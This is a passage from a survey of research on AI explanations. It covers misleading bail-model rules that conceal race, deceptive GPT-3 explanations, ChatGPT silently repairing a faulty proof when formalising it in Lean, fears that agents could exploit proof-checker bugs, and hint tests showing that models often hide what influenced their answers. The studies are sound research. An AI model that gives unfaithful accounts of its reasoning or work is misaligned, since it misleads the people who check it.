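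Langer and colleagues found that a real reason worked better than an empty one when the favour was larger, but writers often leave this out. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the photocopier request with other reasons and found that the kind of reason affected compliance, which suggests that people were listening. According to the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the original paper had 1,514 citations by 2024, many of them uncritical. The Langer study is reasonable evidence that an empty explanation can get a small favour from a stranger, but weak evidence that one would get a doctor to change a prescription.

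### How much an explanation should contain

In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the soundness and completeness of explanations separately. An explanation is sound to the extent that its claims about the system are true, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. Shortening an explanation can reduce either one. It becomes less sound if it describes a simpler model than the one the system runs, and less complete if it describes the real model but omits some of its inputs.

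Seventeen people tried to work out how a music recommender chose its songs, using explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. Completeness mattered more, and certain kinds of added information gave participants a more accurate picture of how the recommender worked. To the researchers' surprise, this information also made the explanations seem more worth the effort of reading.

The study had so few participants that it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for measuring an effect. It also examined understanding, and people who understand a recommender may still accept its bad suggestions. But it is evidence against the assumption behind TEIRESIAS and many later systems that users always benefit when a program shows them less information.

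However, *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) reports that a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found people were less accurate at predicting what a model would do when its explanation was longer. This is compatible with Kulesza's result, because a new kind of information, such as which inputs the system uses, can fill a gap in the reader's understanding, while more items of a familiar kind mostly add work.

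*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* describes an experiment that varied both the amount of information and whether it arrived all at once or in stages. The effect of more detail depended on how it was delivered. An experiment that tests a long explanation only as a single block may therefore understate the effect the same content could have if delivered in stages. P.rex had already used staged delivery, giving mathematicians further detail on request.

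### Rules that leave out race and gender

The loan letter that mentioned only the applicant's repayments contained nothing false, but it left out a decisive factor. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how such an omission affects readers with legal training. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked which of 37 facts about a defendant a program should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted the program to ignore race and gender, and to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

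The researchers then built a program that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. It correctly classified 83% of defendants in a test set as risky or not. They also wrote three explanations, each a set of rules that reproduced the program's classifications almost perfectly. Forty-one of the students each saw either the program's real rules or one of these explanations, and said whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it.

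| What the student saw | Agreement with the program | Students who trusted the program |
|---|---|---|
| The program's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two approved facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the two approved facts but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% and 10% are probably one person each, and the gap between 70% and 88% may be due to chance. The gap between roughly 10% and 70% is much harder to attribute to chance. The reasons students gave also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. The students had seen a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes, but it did little to protect them.

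Lakkaraju and Bastani, like many researchers, call the agreement in the middle column fidelity. This differs from fidelity as defined here, since rules can reproduce a program's outputs without describing how it produces them. They prove that even perfect agreement can mislead. Suppose every case has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are always equal in the data. The program answers "yes" when *x*₂ is at least 0, but the explanation says it does so when *x*₁ is at least 0. The two agree on every case that occurs. If someone changed *x*₁ from 1 to −1 and left *x*₂ alone, the explanation would predict "no", but the program would still answer "yes".

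In a loan scheme, *x*₂ might be the applicant's postcode and *x*₁ her bank branch. If everyone in the penalised postcode uses the same branch and nobody else does, "refused because of your branch" fits every past decision. An applicant who believed this explanation would switch branches and be refused again. Checking the explanation against the lender's files would not expose the error, because no past applicant had only one of the two features. To find it, someone has to change one feature alone and rerun the scheme.

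Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also worked out when a misleading explanation is still possible. Let *L* be the share of cases on which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the program. Let *r* be the share on which the program disagrees with the closest substitute that avoids the prohibited features. Finally, let *a* be the extra error that comes from also avoiding those features when explaining the substitute. An explanation that omits the prohibited features then disagrees with the original program on at most

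*L* + 2*r* + *a*

of cases. The *r* counts twice because the argument passes from the program to its substitute and back. If *L* and *r* are each 1% and *a* is 0.5%, there is an explanation that never mentions race and is wrong about at most 3.5% of defendants. The main requirement is that *r* be small, which happens when other facts about people, such as where they live, allow a program to reconstruct their race.

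The prediction standard discussed earlier has the same problem. Readers of the misleading rules could predict nearly all the program's decisions about real defendants, but they would be wrong about the question that mattered to them, whether a defendant of another race with the same record would get the same result.

An interactive tool may offer a remedy. The researchers let six other students use one to question the program and see how it treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the program. The sample is too small to establish much, but these students could ask about the factor that the other explanations had omitted.

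### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that people would gain little by blindly accepting the AI's answers. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time.

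Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, given as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version.

People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence did better on all three tasks than either unaided people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, their accuracy was 89%, compared with 82% for unaided people. Adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy, which was 88% on the beer reviews when people also saw highlights for the AI's preferred answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. They therefore did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, but these opposite effects were not visible in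 the average.

On the book reviews, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews people found easy. Workers saw the correct answer after every review, so they could quickly learn that the AI made obvious errors, and more of them reported ignoring it. One worker wrote about no longer taking its advice after two wrong answers.

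The researchers also tried to make explanations less one-sided by giving reasons for the AI's preferred answer when its confidence was high and for its top two answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy didn't significantly improve.

Having a person choose the explanations didn't help either. Bansal and colleagues had a researcher pick the highlighted phrases by hand for some beer and book reviews. On the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw these phrases in the adaptive version said in a questionnaire that the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group's decisions were no more accurate.

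### Explanations that people can check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people might accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. In most earlier studies, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the team chose mazes, where an explanation could save a lot of work.

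Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's own accuracy in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

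In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted routes reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In a 50 by 50 maze, checking a highlighted route against the walls is much quicker than solving the maze.

A second study gave another group the same routes in words, such as "left, left, up, right". These were no better than no explanation. The written route and the highlighted line give the same complete and correct information, but a reader of the written route has to match each word to the maze and keep count. Readers of EXPOUND's step-by-step proofs had to do similar work.

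An exploratory third study, with very small groups, made mistakes easier to see. For 15 people, the route turned blue after it passed through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. For another 16, the route stopped at the wall. This version showed less of the route but still reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, so leaving out steps did no harm where the gap revealed the error.

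In a fourth study, 114 people worked on the largest mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and the larger bonus also reduced overreliance. As with Langer's larger favour, people took more care when more was at stake. Overreliance is therefore at least partly a choice about effort, and a better explanation can change that choice by making the AI's answer easier to check.

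Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They listed 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no clear gain. The person and the AI together also outperformed either alone in three of those 24, but people did equally well when shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

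The pattern is impressive, though Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The account would be stronger if someone made those judgements before running the experiments. They suggest one such test, in which an AI labels one of three exits as the nearest. Highlighting only the route to that exit shouldn't help readers much, but showing the routes to all three should, because readers could then compare them.

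The same kind of explanation can help a reader check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the highlights may accurately show what influenced it, but the review may end by calling the film terrible. To find out, the reader has to read the whole review, which was the original task.

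On this account, whether an explanation is faithful is largely irrelevant to a single decision. The maze results support this. The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions and drew the routes themselves, so the routes could not reflect any AI's reasoning, but they still helped. Claude's unfaithful account of carrying the 1 would likewise help someone check the sum.

Fok and Weld limit this claim to people deciding individual cases. They accept that faithful explanations may help people find faults in a model, audit it, or learn over time when to rely on it. The limit matters in cases like the misleading bail rules, because checking individual answers, however many, cannot establish whether a program uses race in its process.

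People also cannot verify many important decisions. A lender who refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, and whether a defendant commits another crime depends partly on events that nobody could predict. An explanation can still let people verify part of a decision. The applicant can check that the lender has the right postcode for her and has added up her points correctly, even if nobody can check the forecast behind the scoring scheme.

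### Convincing reasons for false claims

Unlike a wrong exit in the maze task, which no valid route could reach, a false statement can easily have a convincing argument in its favour, and language models can write one on request. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested such arguments on 1,192 people. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave its verdict, which was deceptive about half the time, and the participant could revise the rating. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

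A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Bansal and colleagues also found, with beer reviews and logic questions, that explanations strengthen the effect of wrong advice. These results extend that finding to deliberately misleading text.

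The claim in the paper's title is less well supported. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones, but they had not registered this comparison in advance. Part of the difference may come from people's starting ratings, because someone who already thinks a false headline is false has little room to move when an honest AI agrees and plenty when a deceptive one disagrees. One of the trivia examples printed in the paper also has its labels reversed. It treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the reply that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This error doesn't affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

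People did respond to the content of the reasons. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the AI's verdict. Invalid explanations were 0.35 points less effective at making people believe false headlines. This fits Folkes better than the popular version of the photocopier study. Checking the logic gives readers limited protection, however, because a valid argument can start from a false premise, and a reader who doesn't know the facts can't detect that by logic. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-3 and would probably leave fewer logical gaps for readers to notice.

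People who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when the AI gave a deceptive reason.

Some recent experiments on language-model explanations, such as those of Mayne and colleagues and Poché and colleagues, can't confirm or overturn these findings. They used other language models in place of human readers, who, unlike models, can get tired or decide that checking isn't worth 1 cent.

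### From crowd workers to professionals

Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts making high-stakes decisions, such as medical diagnoses. The workers in their study spent about 17 seconds on each review. Professionals know more, spend longer and have more to lose, and the maze study suggests that higher stakes lead people to check more. Experts can also verify some explanations that laypeople can't. A doctor, for example, may see at once that a lung cancer program has highlighted something outside the lung.

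Professional work also differs from these experiments in ways that make an AI's mistakes harder to catch. Bansal's workers learned the right answer after every decision, which is probably how the book-review group found out that the AI made obvious mistakes. An auditor or a lender may wait years to learn the right answer, or never learn it. A busy professional may also have less time than a volunteer to follow up a doubtful explanation.

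The few studies of trained people don't suggest that expertise solves the problem. Explanations made Ye and Johnson's auditors more accepting of advice in a field where they couldn't readily verify it, and Fok and Weld would expect acceptance to be a poor guide to quality there. Fok and Weld's list also includes sepsis treatment and fraud detection, and explanations didn't produce complementary performance in either. The law students knew that a bail program shouldn't use race, but that knowledge could help them only if the explanation mentioned race.

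The effect sizes in these experiments probably won't carry over to professional work. Nobody can use 17-second judgements of beer reviews to predict how often a radiologist will accept a wrong diagnosis. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over, because they depend less on who is reading. A professional who can't check an answer has to judge it by how convincing the explanation is, and no reader can object to a factor that the explanation conceals.

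## Whether the written proof matches the checked proof, 1998 to 2026

A proof assistant can check a proof too long for any person to read, so mathematicians do not have to judge a result by how convincing its explanation is. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that the program checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. But most people read the paper or summary that comes with a formal proof rather than the proof itself, and a successful check of the proof does not establish that the text is right.

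In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Robert Pollack separated the question of whether a file contains a proof under the rules of the formal system, which a small independent program can settle, from the question of whether the formal theorem means what people take it to mean. A program cannot settle the second question alone, because the intended meaning exists only in people's heads and in ordinary prose.

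Freek Wiedijk later showed that even a proof assistant's own display can mislead. His paper *Pollack-Inconsistency* found that proof assistants regularly could not correctly read back the formulas they had printed. For example, a system might prove "for all x and y, x = y" about a set with only one member, but leave the name of the set out of the display. The theorem is true, but if a user types the displayed formula back in and the system interprets x and y as numbers, the resulting statement is false.

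### What the theorem says

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four questions to ask about any collection of Lean code in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Buzzard illustrates it with two lines of Lean that amount to this:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

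This statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as meaningful, though it would reject any attempted proof.

A mistake that makes a statement false will prevent anyone from proving it, but one that makes the statement too easy can go unnoticed. For example, if the code required n to be at least 3 and at most 2, the statement would be true because no such n exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

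Long definitions make such mistakes harder to find. In 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, including definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considered the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement was right. His view is reasonable because a slip in the definition of one sporadic group would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. A proof would be much weaker evidence that a theorem was stated correctly if a slip could make the theorem trivial.

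Sometimes the code does not include the main theorem in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the paper and the code together could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

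The website Artificial Wasteland found the same gap when it asked Buzzard's questions about its own 26 Lean files in *The Footprint Moved*. Six checking programs accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (2026), Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor therefore advise mathematicians who use AI to write their Lean code to learn to read Lean statements themselves, which is much less work than reading the proofs.

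### From formal proof to prose

Readers who do not know Lean need a translation. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes Informath, a program that translates by fixed rules, as PROVERB did. Informath first converts a statement from the proof assistants Lean, Rocq or Agda into Dedukti, a minimal formal language. It then maps the Dedukti version to a grammatical structure shared by several human languages, and rules for each language turn this structure into sentences. For example, the English rules produce "x is even" but "x and y are even", while the French rules must also make the adjective agree in gender.

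One of Ranta's examples states that if integers a and c are odd, then ab + bc is even for every integer b. Informath produces this statement in English, French, German and Swedish. The translations preserve the assumptions and make clear that the claim covers every b, but they do not show whether anyone has proved it. In the Agda, Rocq and Lean versions that Ranta prints, the statement is an axiom or postulate, which the system accepts without proof.

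Critics of rule-based translation object that its output is rigid, that it takes a lot of work to build, and that each formal language needs its own system. Ranta's shared intermediate languages largely remove the need for separate systems, and a grammar library covering about 40 human languages reduces the work. Ranta concedes that fluency is still a research problem. Text from earlier systems tended to become harder to read as the statements and proofs grew more complicated, as it did with EXPOUND and Coscoy's method.

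A language model writes more fluently and does not need a rule for every construction. In *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs* (2025), Hattori and colleagues had a language model put each step of a formal proof into words and then summarise the results repeatedly, following the structure of the proof. They compared the output with the textbook proofs on which the formal ones were based, and applied the method to Lean's library. They reported that the method could produce highly readable and accurate proofs.

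This method does not guarantee that the next proof will be accurate too. If the model drops a premise when it summarises one part of an argument, the summary of the whole argument will probably lack it as well. PROVERB's larger steps belonged to a formal proof that a program could expand and check again, whereas a language model's summary is only text. With a rule-based translator, an expert can inspect each rule once and rely on it afterwards, but the prose is stiffer and the vocabulary is limited.

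Even a reliable rule can produce a misleading sentence if a formal term works differently from its nearest English equivalent. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary textbook that defines n as the least natural number for which x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x and y. There is no such number, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. The textbook then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

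Lean has a function that returns the least member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1 without warning. Lean then accepts the equation, which is correct for r = 1, even though the textbook's r does not exist.

Ranta hopes mathematicians will be able to catch mistranslations by having a language model formalise their text and a rule-based program turn the result back into prose. Here the author could miss the error if the program translated Lean's function as "the least natural number such that", because the output would match the textbook's original sentence. A better rule would add "or 0 if there is none".

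### From prose to formal proof

When a language model formalises a written proof, it typically drafts Lean code and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean's acceptance means that the code proves the formal theorem, but the code may not follow the written argument, as Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated with two proofs they gave to ChatGPT.

The first proof was wrong. It concerned the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof claimed that

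p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and that both factors are nonnegative for those values of x. Neither claim is true. At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1 but the claimed product equals −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. ChatGPT, asked to write this argument in Lean, returned a valid proof that used the correct powers of the factors:

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1, so the theorem follows. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the written proof was sound.

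In the second case, the written proof was correct, but ChatGPT replaced it with a different one. The theorem concerns a symmetric matrix A, a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped. It states that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. The written proof changes to a coordinate system in which all off-diagonal entries of A are zero. The diagonal entries are then A's eigenvalues, and the trace of A² is the sum of their squares. The Lean proof instead uses the symmetry of A to show, in the original coordinates, that the trace is the sum of the squares of all of A's entries.

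For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the written method gives 9 + 1 = 10. The Lean method gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both arguments are valid, but the Lean proof does not check the change of coordinates. If the written proof had contained a mistake there, Lean would have accepted the same code.

These exchanges show that the usual procedure rewards a model for repairing a faulty proof without reporting the fault. They are single examples chosen to make a point, so they don't measure how often language models change an argument. The repaired proof resembles the reconstructions that Wick defended, except that here the second argument is the one with the certificate.

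### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

Bastounis and colleagues then examined a much larger case, OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and Lean code, and described the code as formalisations of "the results presented in" that paper and another on the related Euler equations.

One lemma in the paper is about a smooth function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and has an average of zero. It shows that F is the derivative of another function along a fixed slanted direction, and bounds the size of that function and its first m derivatives. The paper's bound uses the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives, but the corresponding theorem in Lean uses the first m + 5.

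The difference comes from adding up infinitely many waves. Both proofs break F into waves, one for each pair of whole-number frequencies, and *k* is that pair's distance from zero. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the heights of the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/*k*^(m+4). Reversing the slanted differentiation can multiply a wave's height by about *k*, and differentiating the result m times can multiply it by about *k*^m. In the paper, this leaves heights that shrink like 1/*k*³. The number of frequency pairs near distance *k* grows in proportion to *k*, so together those waves contribute about 1/*k*², and the total over all distances is finite. The Lean proof uses heights that shrink like 1/*k*⁴, which requires one more derivative.

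By this calculation, four extra derivatives are enough if reversing the slanted differentiation loses no more derivatives than the paper claims. The mismatch therefore doesn't indicate a mistake in the lemma. F has derivatives of every order, and the complete Lean proof works with five. But another mathematician might cite the four-derivative bound, believing that Lean had checked it, when Lean had checked only a weaker one.

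The second mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues describe is larger, because both the bound and the argument for it differ. It appears in a proof that two solutions with the same starting conditions are identical. The paper bounds a quantity involving the pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean version also uses how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper's argument relies on a theorem from the literature that the Lean proof does not use. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment in the period rather than almost every moment.

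Bastounis and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming OpenAI's paper contains an error. They rightly conclude that its written argument needs the same peer review as any other, but they go too far when they write that autoformalisation may offer "no confidence" in the original argument. A Lean proof that followed most of a paper's lemmas would be some evidence that those lemmas had no serious gap. Its value as evidence depends on knowing where the code departs from the paper, so a list of the departures would be the most useful thing to publish with the code.

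Language models may help to produce that list. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the two passages, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes each time. But they had told it that they suspected a mistranslation and where to look, and they still had to check both proofs by hand, which they call highly time-consuming. Relying on AI for the comparison has also failed badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported success with 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who examined them could not find one without a fatal error.

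Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on faithful translation. In their textbook example, a faithful translator has to know whether the number n exists. With polynomials in enough variables, no program can determine this in every case, even with a device that could tell whether any given program will eventually stop. But this limit concerns all possible texts, so people can still compare a particular paper with its code. A translator could also report that the textbook assumes without proof that n exists, instead of settling the question itself.

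### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). There was no paper, so there was no written argument that the code could fail to match, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

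The community that maintains Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of Buzzard's four questions:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Yes. The statement is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
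| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. |
| Could the proof exploit a bug in the checker? | Several independent checkers accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. |

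The first question was unusually easy to answer because Alpöge took the statement from Mathlib instead of writing it himself. But someone could still have altered the local copy of Mathlib to make the statement trivial. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by comparing 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official versions.

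Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which has to accept every proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such programs, and that people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked, but wrote one of the two formally verified checkers partly in response to this worry.

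These checks give very strong grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis but do not explain why it is true. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

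In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them. The Euler result came first, with a readable paper. Next was a Navier–Stokes proof, different from OpenAI's, whose paper had a broadly clear strategy but still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof came last. All three had Lean proofs, so having a Lean proof does not show how well people have digested a result.

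Alpöge could have released a written version, but it was hardly readable. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he first said it was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking and it was 60,000. Torres also describes an opposite case from the same day, when Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. It had no Lean certificate, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

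On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, rewrote the original Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, making it shorter. They also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, so the most compact proof was evidently not the easiest to follow. Similarly, the shortest explanation of MYCIN's advice was not always the clearest.

### Guides that list what they leave out

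People began writing guides to the proof almost immediately. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write one, which was 164 pages long on 21 November and 265 pages the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems and reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It also identifies which ingredients come from the Lean proof and lists what remains to be written.

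This omission is stated openly, which makes it much safer than the unmarked gaps in PROVERB's text. Rubinstein's readers know exactly which claims they must take on trust, and a mathematician can work on one of them without mastering the rest.

The list still needs checking against the code. Rubinstein states the hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, and any of these translations from Lean could be wrong. If one were worded too strongly, it might be false even though the Riemann hypothesis is true. The guide's deduction would then be valid but prove nothing, and the Lean certificate would not reveal the problem.

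*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a shorter derivation that builds on Rubinstein's account and Sernau's simplification. It starts from an average of a weighted sum over certain primes and shows how the hypothesis would follow. Holtz states in the abstract that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound this requires. Both guides therefore explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the hard estimate more fully than they explain the estimate itself.

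Lean can check some of these larger steps separately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated guide that divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean source. The guide isolates two of the implications, including the one from the hard estimate to the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean checked each with its starting point as an explicit assumption. For that step, Lean has checked the summary as well as the full proof. The reader still has to compare the English description of the estimate with the formal assumption, but this is one statement instead of 17 million lines.

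## Whether language models report their own reasoning, 2020 to 2026

Researchers test a language model's explanations by changing the question, the explanation or the model and seeing what happens to the answer. They need these experiments because the model leaves no record to check its explanations against, whereas mathematicians who doubt a paper's prose can compare it with the Lean code.

This work began before models routinely wrote out their reasoning, a practice that spread from 2022 with chain-of-thought prompting. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, recount that in 2020 Hase and Bansal judged explanations by whether they helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Others had already shown that a model could give two contradictory explanations after an inconsequential change to its prompt.

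### Working, report or neither

A chain of thought can be part of the computation. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out before it writes the next token. The model can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result into the text and reading it back later. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes components that specialise in this. In a counting task, for example, these components look up "Step 4" in the text in order to write "Step 5".

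A chain of thought can also report on the computation, as when a model writes that it is following a professor's suggestion, or it can do neither. Pan and colleagues note that written reasoning improves performance substantially mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and often makes a negligible difference on questions of knowledge or common sense. On these questions, a model may reach an answer immediately and then write several sentences that neither affect the answer nor describe where it came from.

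Text can be part of a model's computation and still describe that computation poorly. Suppose a model sees that a professor favours answer B, writes three arguments for B without mentioning the professor, and then relies on those arguments. The arguments helped produce the answer, but the reader can't tell why the model argued only for B.

An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have helped to produce that answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats free-text explanations and chains of thought as separate forms. Many users see a third form, a summary of the chain of thought. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. Anthropic and Google introduced similar summaries in 2025. A summary can omit a factor that the chain of thought mentions, so testing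 the chain of thought does not establish that the summary is faithful.

### Planting a hint

The most widely used test plants a factor and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to B.
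4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue. Their share is the disclosure rate.

The advantage of this test is that the researcher knows one decisive factor without having to look inside the model.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they used cues such as a pattern in the positions of the answers to the example questions, and found that models followed these cues without mentioning them. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* says this ruled out the simple view that the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

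In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young notes that explanations omitting the hint were longer than those mentioning it, so the models did not omit it simply for lack of space.

Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied by the kind of hint. Models disclosed only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency with earlier answers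 and 53.9% of those that cited a professor's opinion.

These rates also depend on how researchers count. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the professor hints, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Classification is difficult partly because a model can mention the professor without saying that the professor influenced its answer, for example by noting at the end that the professor happens to agree.

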